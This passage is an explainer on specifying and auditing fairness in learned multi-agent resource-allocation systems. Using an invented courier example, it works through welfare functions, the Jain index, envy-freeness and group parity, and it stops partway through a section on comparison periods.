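# Fairness and transparency in learned multi-agent resource-allocation policies: what can be specified and audited

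## How software agents learn to allocate resources

In multi-agent resource allocation, several decision-makers acting at once divide a scarce resource among several parties. The resource may be delivery work, taxi passengers, radio bandwidth or places in a housing programme. In a learned system, programs called agents use reinforcement learning to find the rules for dividing the resource, rather than having a programmer write them. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and shifts towards actions that score well. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats the method as a general framework for making decisions in sequence, under uncertainty and with delayed consequences.

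*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes one such system, already in use at the food-delivery company DoorDash, that makes hundreds of millions of learned decisions a day. Learned rules can divide a resource efficiently and still leave one party with almost nothing. Because the rules come from training, there may be no line of code that can be identified as the cause.

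### Three couriers and their agents

In this invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe deliver meals in one town from six to ten in the evening. Jobs are dispatched in rounds, every five minutes. In each round, each courier can take one open job or wait, and no two couriers can take the same job. Each courier has an agent, a program that makes this choice for them.

Ana, the courier with rent to pay, is distinct from her agent, which is software that maximises a score. Ana is the beneficiary, meaning the person or group whose gains count in a fairness claim. Real systems often don't have one agent for each beneficiary. DoorDash's system has one agent per store and none per courier. *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (Yao, 2026) proposes a system in which each agent represents one delivery platform in one cell of the city map.

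The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where all three couriers are, which jobs are open and what they pay, and which kitchens are running late. An *observation* is the part of the state that one agent receives. Ana's agent might receive her position and the jobs within two kilometres, but not Ben's position. Yao's platforms face the same limit for commercial and privacy reasons. Each has data only on its own orders and its own dealings with couriers, who may be carrying a competitor's order.

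An *action* is a choice open to the agent, here claiming a particular job or waiting. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. It usually uses the history of observations, because a single observation can leave out too much. For example, if a job near Ana vanished a minute ago, another courier is probably close by. The three policies together form the *joint policy*.

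After each round an agent receives a *reward*, a single number. Suppose for now that it is the fee in pounds for any job the courier completed in that round. The *return* is the total reward over time, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If Ana earns £6, then nothing, then £10, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the discounted return is 6 + 0 + 8.1 = 14.1, although Ana has earned £16. The discount is used for training, so claims about who earned what should normally use the undiscounted sums. In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) collect those sums, one per agent or group, into a *payoff vector*, which most fairness measures take as input.

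Many learning methods rest on an estimate called the *action-value function*, or Q-function. For agent $i$ with observation $o_i$, it gives the expected return from taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q(o_i, a) = \mathbb{E}[\,G_i \mid o_i, a\,]$$

Here $G_i$ is that agent's return, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the ways the rest of the shift could go.

Ana's agent might have to choose between a job that pays £8 and ends in a quiet suburb and one that pays £6 and ends beside the station, where orders are plentiful. The £6 job can easily have the higher Q-value, because Q also takes into account the jobs likely to follow.

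The agent starts with poor estimates and corrects them from experience. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard rule, Q-learning, which moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. For example, if the job at the station pays 6, the best option in the next round has an estimated value of 14, and the discount factor is 0.9, the target is 6 + 0.9 × 14 = 18.6. If the old estimate for the station job is 15 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 15 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 15.36. Over many thousands of rounds, these updates make the estimates useful. The estimates for a handful of situations would fit in a table that a person could read. Realistic problems have far too many situations for that, so a neural network (a function with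 many adjustable parameters) supplies the estimates instead, which causes much of the difficulty in explaining these systems.

This set-up is formally called a *Markov game*. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its players, its states, each player's available actions and reward function, the probabilities of moving between states, and a discount factor.

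### Who decides, and who could give a reason

Agents can share out the evening's jobs under three arrangements, which differ in where the information sits when a decision falls due.

With a *central arbitrator*, each agent sends its Q-values to one program, and that program decides who gets what. Kumar and Yeoh write the arbitrator's problem as

$$\max_{x} \sum_i \sum_a x_i(a)\, Q(o_i, a)$$

where $x_i(a)$ is 1 if agent $i$ gets action $a$ and 0 otherwise. Every agent must get exactly one action, and the agents together cannot use more of any resource than there is. Suppose two jobs are open and the agents report these values:

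| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Ben | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Chloe | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Ana's agent puts the highest value on job 1, but the best assignment gives job 1 to Ben and job 2 to Ana while Chloe waits, for a total of 11 + 9 + 5 = 25. No other assignment gets above 22. If Ana or Chloe asks for a reason, whoever runs the arbitrator can give one, because the valuations, the rule and the result are all in one place and anyone can redo the sum. The reason would be that giving Ben job 1 made the total higher, which doesn't explain why Ben's agent valued the job at 11.

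The arbitrator works with separate valuations because choosing from them takes much less computation than having a single controller learn a value for every combination of actions. With four options per courier, there are 64 combinations for three couriers and about a billion billion for thirty. Kumar and Yeoh note that when each courier takes at most one job, a standard matching algorithm can choose the assignments quickly.

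The most common arrangement in research, according to Amato, is *centralised training for decentralised execution*. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use everything, including all three couriers' positions and actions and the true state. Once the shift starts, each agent acts on its own observations alone. The central component that compared the agents' choices during training is no longer used, so no part of the live system works out the division of jobs as a whole. The developers can answer for the reward they chose and the training they ran, and for a particular decision by Ana's agent they can show what it observed and how it scored its options. In one family of these methods, the algorithm trains the agents' scores, or values, so that their sum matches the team's expected return, and Amato points out that an individual value need not estimate any particular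 return. A score of 12 for "claim job 1" therefore does not mean that Ana can expect to earn £12.

In the remaining arrangement, *decentralised training and execution*, each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of its surroundings. This is the only option when the agents cannot train together, for instance because they belong to three different firms. Its well-known weakness is that the other agents change as they learn, so what one agent has learned can go out of date, and learning may never settle. For example, Ben's agent may learn that the station is a good place to wait because Ana's agent has not discovered it yet, but a week later Ana's agent has. The arrangement still often works reasonably well. Amato reports that, among methods that adjust policies directly, decentralised training frequently does about as well as training with central information. When two agents claim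 the same job, a rule such as first come, first served or a random draw has to settle it. Each firm could answer for its own agent, and whoever runs the tie-break could answer for that, but no one decides the overall division of jobs among the three couriers.

Deployed systems can mix these arrangements. At DoorDash, the store agents learn from pooled data, and each then acts on local conditions. About every 20 seconds, each agent picks a multiplier between 0.8 and 1.2 that changes how heavily a central optimiser weighs speed against batching (giving one courier several orders at once). The optimiser, rather than the agents, then matches couriers to orders. If a courier asked why an order went elsewhere, the answer would need to cover both the optimiser and the multiplier.

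### Shared rewards, individual rewards and totals

So far each agent has received an *individual* reward, its own courier's fee, which makes the agents rivals. They could instead receive a *shared* reward, where all three get the same number, such as the team's total fees for the round. Ben's agent then scores the same whether Ana or Ben completes a £10 job, so it has a reason to leave the job to whoever is nearer. Cooperative methods, including nearly all those in Amato's survey, assume a shared reward.

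Neither individual rewards nor a shared reward makes the division fair. With individual rewards, each agent maximises its own return, regardless of how the others fare. A shared reward depends only on the total, not on how it is divided. Suppose one joint policy earns the three couriers £90, £30 and £0 over a shift and another earns them £40 each. Both add up to £120, so training on the total favours neither, and which one emerges may depend on accidents such as where the couriers began. If the unequal policy earned £121, training would favour it. Adding up individual rewards creates the same problem. Xu and colleagues show that the sum of the agents' expected returns is exactly the utilitarian objective, which ranks outcomes by total alone, and they warn that it can produce "leader-follower" patterns in which some agents lose out for the sake of the collective score.

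In an example from Kumar and Yeoh, four agents compete for a single job over 100 steps. Whoever holds the job earns 1 per step, but must give it up, earning nothing for that step, before another agent can take over. If one agent keeps the job throughout, it earns 100 and the other three get nothing. Simple turn-taking splits the reward evenly but wastes half the steps, for a total of 50. The best equal split has few handovers and reaches a total of 96, or 24 each. A system that maximises the total will therefore let one agent keep the job throughout, because that total is four units higher than the best equal split.

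The reward at DoorDash is an average rather than a sum, but it also doesn't measure how work or pay is divided among individual couriers. For each region, it combines the average delivery time with the average extra time couriers spend beyond a direct trip, and the policy is trained to reduce both. In a two-week experiment across roughly 4,000 regions, Wu and colleagues found that the learned policy raised the share of batched orders by about half a percentage point and cut couriers' active time by a little over a second per delivery, with no significant change in delivery time. A policy could score well on this reward whether the savings were spread evenly or went mostly to a few couriers. Wu and colleagues recommend monitoring workload effects.

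A system with a shared reward may store only the team's total. Nobody can later work out from a total of 120 that the couriers earned 90, 30 and 0, so checking the division requires recording each courier's earnings separately from the start.

### Training methods, episodes and seeds

Two training methods, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and QMIX, come up repeatedly in work on fair allocation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which adjusts a policy towards actions that did better than expected. It clips the training objective so that moving far from the previous policy in one update brings no further gain. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, which learns a value function for each agent and, during training only, combines them through a "mixing network".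 The network's output never falls when one agent's value rises, so when each agent picks its own best action, the team also gets the best joint action according to the combined estimate.

PPO has two common multi-agent versions: MAPPO, which trains with a central evaluator, and IPPO, or "independent" PPO. The name IPPO can mislead because, as Amato notes, standard implementations have all the agents share one network during training, which makes the training centralised.

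An *episode* is one complete run from a starting situation to an end. For the couriers, it is one shift, after which the town resets. Training takes many episodes. The length of an episode matters for fairness because a division that looks unequal over one shift may even out over twenty.

A *seed* is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of "random" events, so others can repeat a run. *TANDEM* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of seed. *Environment seeds* generate the simulated worlds, which for the couriers would include what orders appear, where and when. The *training seed* controls the network's starting parameters, the random element in the agents' choices during learning, and the order in which the algorithm goes through its data. *TANDEM* tests each trained policy on 100 worlds not used in training, but it trains only one policy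 per method, so it presents its comparisons as conditional on that one training seed.

The same code can produce a different division of resources when trained with a different seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes for 100 households, using 22 seeds that each fixed the randomness in both the world and the learning. Policies and outcomes varied substantially from seed to seed. Sharma tentatively suggests that learning settles into one of a few distinct tax regimes, depending on where it starts. In the courier case, Ana might work the station in a team trained with one seed, and Chloe in a team trained with another. A finding that the first team divides the work fairly would not carry over to the second.

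### Specifying and auditing

To *specify* fairness is to state it precisely enough that two people with the same records would agree on whether it was met. "Over each shift, no courier earns less than 80% of the average of the three" is a specification, though not necessarily a good one, while "Jobs should go round fairly" is too vague to count. If the couriers earn £90, £30 and £0, the average is £40 and the minimum is £32, so Ben and Chloe both fall short.

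To *audit* a system is to test whether it meets a stated criterion, using either a tester other than the builder or a procedure that others can repeat. An auditor needs only trustworthy pay records to check the 80% rule, but needs more information to learn *why* Chloe earned nothing. How much more depends on which arrangement produced the division.

The job of making a learned division fair, and showing that it is, runs in this order:

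1. Choose a fairness criterion.
2. Decide whose outcomes to compare, and over what period.
3. Build the criterion into the agents' rewards or training objective, or enforce it through a constraint or at the moment of allocation.
4. Explain what the team has learned, including any roles that its members have fallen into.
5. Test the trained policy in situations that it did not meet in training.
6. Audit the system in use, and state what the audit could not establish.

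## Choosing a fairness criterion

Suppose three training runs, each with a different reward, have produced three joint policies for the couriers Ana, Ben and Chloe. The table gives each courier's earnings over a week, in tens of pounds, and four scores for each policy. The choice of period is a separate decision.

| Joint policy | Payoffs (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Total | Lowest | Product | Jain index |
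|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | (10, 6, 2) | 18 | 2 | 120 | 0.771 |
| Near-equal | (6, 6, 5) | 17 | 5 | 180 | 0.993 |
| Equal | (5, 5, 5) | 15 | 5 | 125 | 1 |

The lopsided policy has the highest total, the near-equal policy has the highest product, and the equal policy has the highest Jain index. Which policy is fairest depends on which of these measures should count, and more data on earnings would not settle that.

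### Welfare functions

A *welfare function* turns a payoff vector into a single score, with a higher score for a better division. Kumar and Yeoh give three properties that designers may want it to have. It should be impartial, so that (10, 6, 2) and (2, 6, 10) score the same. It should reward transfers to a worse-off person that narrow the gap between the two people, so that the score rises if Ana gives Chloe one unit. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle. Finally, it should allow no waste, so that the score rises if some people gain and nobody loses. The sum of the payoffs is impartial and allows no waste, but transfers leave it unchanged.

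*α-fairness* is a family of welfare functions with one adjustable number, α, which the designer sets at 0 or above. For payoffs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the score is

$$F_\alpha = \sum_i U_\alpha(z_i), \qquad U_\alpha(z) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha \neq 1 \\ \ln z & \alpha = 1 \end{cases}$$

At α = 0, this is the total payoff. At α = 1, it is the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, which ranks policies in the same order as their product, the *Nash welfare*. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches the *max-min* criterion, which ranks policies by their lowest payoff. For the couriers, the lopsided policy scores best when α is below about 0.34, and the near-equal policy scores best when α is above it. The equal policy never scores best, because the near-equal policy gives Chloe the same payoff and the other two higher payoffs.

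Max-min without a tie-breaking rule allows waste. The near-equal and equal policies tie because the lowest payoff is 5 in both, although Ana and Ben both do better under the near-equal one. Designers can break such ties by comparing the second-lowest payoffs, then the third-lowest, and so on. The Nash product also produces ties when a courier earns nothing, because the product is then zero whatever the others earn. For example, (9, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 0) tie.

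*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) gives a closely related definition from telecommunications, *proportional fairness*. An allocation $x^*$ is proportionally fair if, for every feasible alternative $x$, the percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less:

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i(x) - u_i(x^*)}{u_i(x^*)} \le 0$$

Any allocation that passes this test also has the highest product, but when there are only a few separate options, the allocation with the highest product can fail the test. Switching from the near-equal policy to the lopsided one raises Ana's pay by 67% and cuts Chloe's by 60%, a net gain of 7 percentage points. The near-equal policy therefore fails, even though it has the highest product of the three. If the firm can alternate between policies, it can run the lopsided one for one week in twelve and use the near-equal one otherwise. Average earnings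 are then (6.33, 6, 4.75), the product rises to 180.5, and the mixture passes. Anyone who claims that a system is "proportionally fair" therefore needs to state which alternatives the developer considered.

The *generalised Gini function* weights people by rank. It sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest, $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(n)}$, and computes

$$F_{\mathrm{GGF}} = \sum_i w_i\, z_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

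Equal weights rank policies the same way the total does, and putting all the weight on the lowest payoff gives max-min. The criterion has all three properties only if the weights are positive and strictly decreasing, as *DECAF* (2025), a method for learning fair allocations, requires. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the lopsided policy scores 4.67, the near-equal policy 5.5 and the equal policy 5. The lopsided policy scores higher than the near-equal one only if the smallest weight is more than three-quarters of the largest.

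A small error in these formulas can reverse how they rank policies. *DECAF* prints the α-fairness formula without the divisor 1 − α. Its experiments use α = 1, where the divisor isn't used, but at α = 2 the printed version gives the lopsided policy 0.77, the equal policy 0.60 and the near-equal policy 0.53. Maximising it would therefore select the lopsided policy, which is the worst for Chloe. Anyone checking a specification can catch this error by scoring a few made-up payoff vectors.

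### The Jain index

The *Jain index* measures equality alone:

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i z_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i z_i^2}$$

*Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) lists uses of the index in computer networks, where engineers use it to compare ways of sharing capacity. If $k$ of $n$ people share everything equally and the rest get nothing, the index is $k/n$. The lopsided policy's score of 0.771 is therefore about what you would get if 77% of people shared everything equally and the rest got nothing.

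The index is impartial and rises when a transfer narrows a gap, but it does not account for waste. Weekly pay of £50 each and of 50p each both score 1. The equal policy scores higher than the near-equal one, even though it pays Ana and Ben £10 a week less each and Chloe no more. A system trained on the index alone can therefore improve its score by destroying earnings. A sign of this is that the index rises while the total falls and the lowest payoff stays the same.

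For this reason designers usually pair an equality index with a measure of efficiency. Kumar and Yeoh use $(1-\beta) \times \text{total} + \beta \times \text{fairness score}$, with β between 0 and 1. The effect of β depends on the payoff units, so a published β means little without them. With the Jain index and payoffs in tens of pounds, the near-equal policy scores highest for any β between about 0.82 and 0.997. If the developer switches to pounds, the total becomes ten times larger while the index stays the same, and β must exceed about 0.98 for that policy to score highest.

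*The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) considers households that schedule their appliances to avoid a blackout. It separately scores the strain on the grid, the average inconvenience to households, and how evenly that inconvenience is spread, so the operator can see which of the three a change has made worse. Welfare functions and equality indices are nonetheless mathematically related. *An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness* (2009) uses five axioms to derive a single family of measures that includes both the α-fair welfare functions and the Jain equality index.

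### Units and zero points

All the scores so far assume that a unit of payoff means the same for Ana as for Chloe. That is reasonable for pounds, but much less safe for satisfaction ratings, self-reported costs, or the Q-values of separately trained agents. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) classifies criteria by how much comparison between people each one assumes.

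The total needs a common unit. Suppose that Chloe's payoffs come in a unit one-third the size, so that her 2, 5 and 5 become 6, 15 and 15. The totals change from 18, 17 and 15 to 22, 27 and 25, and the near-equal policy overtakes the lopsided one although nothing has happened to anybody. The products simply triple, to 360, 540 and 375, and keep their order. Max-min, α-fairness in general and the Jain index need a common zero as well as a common unit, according to Hall and colleagues. The generalised Gini function does too, since it has to sort people by payoff. (Their list presents the Jain index as something to minimise, which would select the least equal division. It should be maximised.)

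The Nash product needs no common unit, but only because it multiplies together each person's gain over a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can decide the result. If the firm also pays each courier a weekly retainer of £100, and the retainer counts as earnings, the lopsided and near-equal policies both have a product of 3,840. With any larger retainer, the lopsided policy has the higher product. The £100 retainer also raises the lopsided policy's Jain index from 0.771 to 0.96.

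A fairness criterion that relies on people's own figures can reward exaggeration. In an example from Hall and colleagues, two electric cars with identical needs share a limited supply of charge. A standard method, which sets one internal price for capacity, gives each car half. If one car's stated costs triple, the method gives that car about 66%, which is right only if its need really is greater. A criterion that ignores scale removes this incentive to exaggerate, but it also discards real information about need. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) illustrates this loss with priority lanes on a motorway at rush hour. When the operator maximises the Nash product for each day separately, drivers get the same share of each time slot however urgent their journeys are.

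This matters for the best-known formal argument for the Nash product. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it is the only criterion, apart from rescalings that leave its ranking unchanged, that satisfies four axioms. Three are the no-waste property, impartiality and a continuity condition. The fourth makes the ranking of two policies depend only on the ratio of each person's payoffs under the two, which builds in independence from units. The generalised Gini function does not satisfy this fourth axiom. With the weights above, tripling Ana's unit gives the lopsided policy 8 and the near-equal policy 7.5, reversing their order. The theorem is a good reason to use the Nash product when units are not comparable, but a weaker one when the payoffs are pounds in a pay record. Mandal and Gan also prove that the policy with the highest product gives everyone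 at least $1/n$ of what they would get under the max-min policy, which with thirty couriers is a guarantee of only a thirtieth.

### Fair shares and envy

People may want different things, and a list of payoffs hides this. Fair-division theory therefore uses each agent's own valuation of every share. Let $R$ be everything on offer, $X_i$ the share that agent $i$ receives, and $u_i$ that agent's valuation. *Proportionality* requires each of the $n$ agents to get at least $1/n$ of the whole by its own valuation:

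$$u_i(X_i) \ge \frac{u_i(R)}{n}$$

*Envy-freeness* requires that no agent prefer another's share: $u_i(X_i) \ge u_i(X_j)$ for every pair. If valuations add up across items and nothing is left over, every envy-free division is proportional. With three or more agents, a proportional division can still leave one agent envying another.

Envy and inequality are different things, as two invented pairs of couriers show.

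| Pair | Courier | Value of own share | Value of the other's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, with envy | Ana | 5 | 7 |
| | Ben | 5 | 4 |
| Unequal, without envy | Dina | 9 | 6 |
| | Emil | 5 | 3 |

Ana and Ben have a Jain index of 1, but Ana would rather have Ben's jobs. Emil wouldn't swap shares with Dina, even though she gets nearly twice as much out of hers as he does out of his, perhaps because she likes long rural trips and he hates them.

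When items cannot be split, envy is often unavoidable: if there is one job and two couriers want it, one of them will envy the other. The usual relaxation is *envy-freeness up to one item*, or EF1, under which any envy must vanish once some single item $r$ is taken out of the other agent's share:

$$u_i(X_i) \ge u_i(X_j \setminus \{r\})$$

If Ben's share includes a job that Ana values at 2 or more, the first pair meets EF1. An EF1 division always exists, and taking turns to pick produces one. Whoever picks second prefers each of their own picks to anything the first picker takes later, so only the first picker's opening choice can cause envy. EF1 can still be a weak guarantee. If one job is a £200 catering order and the rest pay £5, missing the catering order doesn't count as unfair under EF1.

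### Unequal starting points

EF1 does not account for differences in what people had beforehand, but some programmes exist to correct those differences. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) describes the Indian charity ARMMAN, which runs a mobile health programme for new mothers and can make only a limited number of calls each week. ARMMAN wants engagement to be equal across demographic groups after the calls, so it gives priority to mothers who started with low engagement.

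To express this aim, they add a starting utility $b_i$ to each side of the EF1 condition:

$$u_i(X_i) + b_i \ge u_i(X_j \setminus \{r\}) + b_j$$

The condition applies whenever $X_j$ is not empty. This change removes the guarantee that a fair division exists. In their counterexample, every way of handing out four identical items between two agents leaves one envying the other, even after one item is removed from the other's share. One agent, here Jo, starts at 1 and values each item at 3. The other, here Ida, starts at 10 and values each item at 10. If they take two each, Jo has 7 and values Ida's position at 13 after the removal of one item. Giving Jo fewer items makes this worse. If Jo gets three, Jo has 10 and does not envy Ida, but Ida has 20 and values Jo's position at 21 after the removal. If Jo gets all four, Ida has 10 and values Jo's position at 31 after the removal.

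Jo and Ida disagree about how much compensation is enough. Jo needs three items to close the gap of 9, but by Ida's valuation a single item would more than close it. Boehmer and Kreisel also prove that deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The decision remains practical for a small, fixed number of agents.

Their alternative, *minimum-EF1-init*, always has a solution. When a better-off agent compares shares, it first sets aside some of the poorer agent's items as compensation, judged by how much the items are worth to poorer agents, and applies EF1 to the rest. Modified turn-taking finds such a division. Agents with the lowest starting utility pick alone until they catch up with the next group, which then joins them. Jo would pick three items, reach a utility of 10, and leave the fourth item to Ida. Both the criterion and the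 procedure require the allocator to know the starting utilities and everyone to accept them as comparable, which is a demanding assumption for something like health or prior hardship.

### Parity between groups

Group criteria ask whether a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, makes a difference to outcomes. Let $s$ be 1 for people with the attribute and 0 for those without it. *Group parity*, or demographic parity, requires equal averages:

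$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid s=1] = \mathbb{E}[z \mid s=0]$$

*Conditional parity* requires group parity within each level of some legitimate factor $\ell$, such as hours worked. For example, a full shift might pay everyone £80 and a half shift £40. If eight of ten men but only four of ten women work full shifts, men average £72 and women £56, so conditional parity holds but group parity fails. Which result matters depends on why the women work shorter shifts. If the dispatch policy offers them fewer full shifts, shift length is part of the unfairness, and conditioning on it hides the problem.

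*Counterfactual fairness* compares each agent's expected reward with what it would be if the attribute were different. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies all three ideas to teams of learning agents. Its counterfactual flips every agent's attribute at once, which changes conditions for the whole team. In the paper's experiments, the attribute makes an agent move more slowly while it gathers resources. Parity in that setting requires equal rewards despite a real difference in ability, which goes well beyond treating agents alike.

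La Malfa and colleagues define group parity over pairs of agents that match on every other attribute, which already controls for any legitimate factor, whereas the formula above compares whole groups. They also measure violations by adding up signed differences, so gaps of +4 in one pair and −4 in another cancel out. An auditor should add up absolute differences, as their training penalty does. Parity of any kind also doesn't constrain how payoffs are distributed within a group, so payoffs of 10 and 0 in one group match payoffs of 5 and 5 in another.

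### Equality, priority, claims and preferences

These formulas rest on different views about why a division matters morally. In the move from the near-equal policy to the equal one, Ana and Ben lose £10 a week and Chloe gains nothing. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) examines the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. On that view, the move is in one way an improvement because it removes the inequality. Parfit's *levelling-down objection* is that a change that harms some people and helps nobody is not better in any way. In the starkest example, the view implies that blinding the sighted would be in one way good because it would make them equal to the blind.

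Most egalitarians also want people to be better off, so they can answer that levelling down is worse overall. Parfit (2012) replies that this misses the point, because the objection is to the claim that levelling down is good in any way. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist the objection, and the dispute remains open. Designers can accept the mixed view, which values both equality and total benefit, without settling this dispute, but they then face a problem that Parfit raises. He asks whether it is better for everyone to be at 150, or for half to be at 200 and half at some lower number. People may find it hard to say when the lower number is in a range of perhaps 120 to 150. There is no principled exchange rate between equality and total benefit, but designers must choose one to set β.

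The *priority view* avoids the objection. As Parfit defines it, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off. α-fairness with α above 0 has this structure, since each person's term depends only on their own payoff. At α = 1, raising Chloe from 2 to 3 adds 0.41 to the score, and raising Ana from 10 to 11 adds 0.10. The generalised Gini function is more comparative, since an extra pound for Chloe can count for less because Ben's earnings have dropped below hers.

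Parfit's argument concerns units of benefit, though, and an extra £10 usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. Someone who cares only about total benefit may therefore also want α above 0 when payoffs are in pounds. Two designers can agree on α = 1 for pay but disagree about whether to use α = 1 for years of healthy life.

Parfit describes another egalitarian view, on which inequality is objectionable only when it results from how people treat one another. An allocator would then have to treat people equally but might not have to compensate for existing differences, which supports ordinary EF1 over the version with starting utilities. People who think inequality is bad in itself have a reason to compensate for it whatever its source.

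The philosopher John Broome instead defines fairness as satisfying *claims*, which are duties owed to particular people, in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, give the example of Romeo, who owes 20 to one person and 60 to another but has only 40 left. Paying them 10 and 30 is fair, but on Broome's account paying 5 and 15 and keeping the rest is just as fair, because the proportions are the same. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome accepting that fairness can be perfect even if nobody gets anything. The Jain index also stays the same when every allocation is reduced by the same proportion. Wintein and Heilmann add to Broome's account an absolute requirement to satisfy claims as far as possible, which takes precedence over proportionality when the two conflict.

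Taking claims into account can reverse the verdict on the couriers. If Ana worked five evenings that week, Ben three and Chloe one, the lopsided policy paid each of them £20 an evening. Need can also strengthen a claim, as when one applicant for a housing place is sleeping on the street and another has a short lease. A single place can't be divided, so Broome's theory recommends a lottery in which each applicant's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. The designer has to specify who has a claim, how strong it is and why, because the formula doesn't supply this.

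Envy-freeness is appealing for a different reason: nobody has to decide what is good for someone else. In 1967, the economist Duncan Foley proposed calling a division equitable if nobody would want to change places with anyone else. This test uses only each person's own preferences, so it needs no common unit. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, calls a division fair if it is both envy-free and efficient. But envy isn't always a good complaint. A courier who stayed at home all week could envy Ana's pay, and removing that envy would mean paying people the same whether or not they worked.

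### The data each criterion needs

A criterion is open to later audit only if someone keeps the data that it uses.

| Criterion | Data to keep | Comparison between people |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Each person's payoff | Common unit |
| Max-min, α-fairness, generalised Gini, Jain index | Each person's payoff, plus α or the weights | Common unit and zero |
| Nash product | Each person's payoff and benchmark | None |
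| Claims | Payoffs, and the amount and strength of each claim | Strength of claims |
| Proportionality | Each agent's value for its own share and for everything on offer | None |
| Envy-freeness | Each agent's value for every share | None |
| EF1 | Each agent's value for every item, and who got it | None |
| EF1 with starting utilities | As for EF1, plus starting utilities | Common scale for starting utilities |
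| Group parity | Payoffs and group membership | Common unit |
| Conditional parity | As for group parity, plus the legitimate factor | Common unit |
| Counterfactual fairness | A simulator or model that can rerun the system with attributes swapped | Common unit |

An auditor can calculate the total, max-min, α-fairness, the generalised Gini function and the Jain index from ordinary pay records. Measuring envy takes more data, because pay records show what Ana earned from her own jobs but not what Ben's jobs would have been worth to her. The auditor has to estimate that value, which is far easier if the firm stores the open jobs and each agent's valuations in every round. Checking group parity requires attributes that many firms avoid collecting, often for privacy reasons. A firm without these records can still publish an envy-freeness or parity criterion, but nobody can check afterwards whether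 it was met.

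## Deciding who is compared and over what period

Two people with the same pay records could disagree about whether a firm had met the criterion "No courier earns less than 80% of the average." One might check every shift and the other every month, or one might count fees and the other fees minus fuel. A criterion becomes a specification only when the designer states whose outcomes it compares, how they are measured, over what period, and whether it has to hold on average across many runs or in each individual run.

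### Whose outcomes, and in what measure

The agents' returns are the easiest numbers to compare, because the training code already produces them. The agents' purpose determines whether that comparison is meaningful. The fees that Ana's agent collects are her pay, but nobody receives the returns of DoorDash's store agents as income. If one of six warehouse robots does twice as much lifting as the others, the owner has a maintenance problem, but the robots are just tools and equal workloads need not matter to anyone.

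In *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024), a single agent receives a separate reward for each beneficiary, and a beneficiary can be a whole racial, gender or religious group.

Published results need the same check. One experiment in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid where an agent harvests apples, melons, berries and wheat, and the four crops are the parties whose totals should be even. This is a reasonable test of whether an algorithm can balance four totals, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm is fair to anyone.

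The measure needs to be chosen as carefully as the people and the period. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) makes it an explicit part of the specification, as a function that takes the history so far and returns one number per person. The function could count goods, add up rewards or estimate envy. In the paper's lending simulation, it counts loans received. Each borrower's credit score is also their probability of repaying, and it falls by 0.1 after a default. One of the two groups starts with scores of 0.5, so about half of its first loans will end in default and a lower score, yet each one counts as a benefit. The two groups can receive equal numbers of loans while defaults accumulate in one of them.

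### One good a day for ten days

Suppose one indivisible good arrives each day for ten days and is worth 1 to whichever of two people, A and B, receives it. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Expected payoffs (A, B) | Result of a run | Lower expected payoff | Expected lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | 10–0 | 0 | 0 |
| One toss for all ten days | (5, 5) | 10–0 or 0–10 | 5 | 0 |
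| A toss each day | (5, 5) | 5–5 in 24.6% of runs | 5 | 3.77 |
| Alternation | (5, 5) | 5–5 | 5 | 5 |

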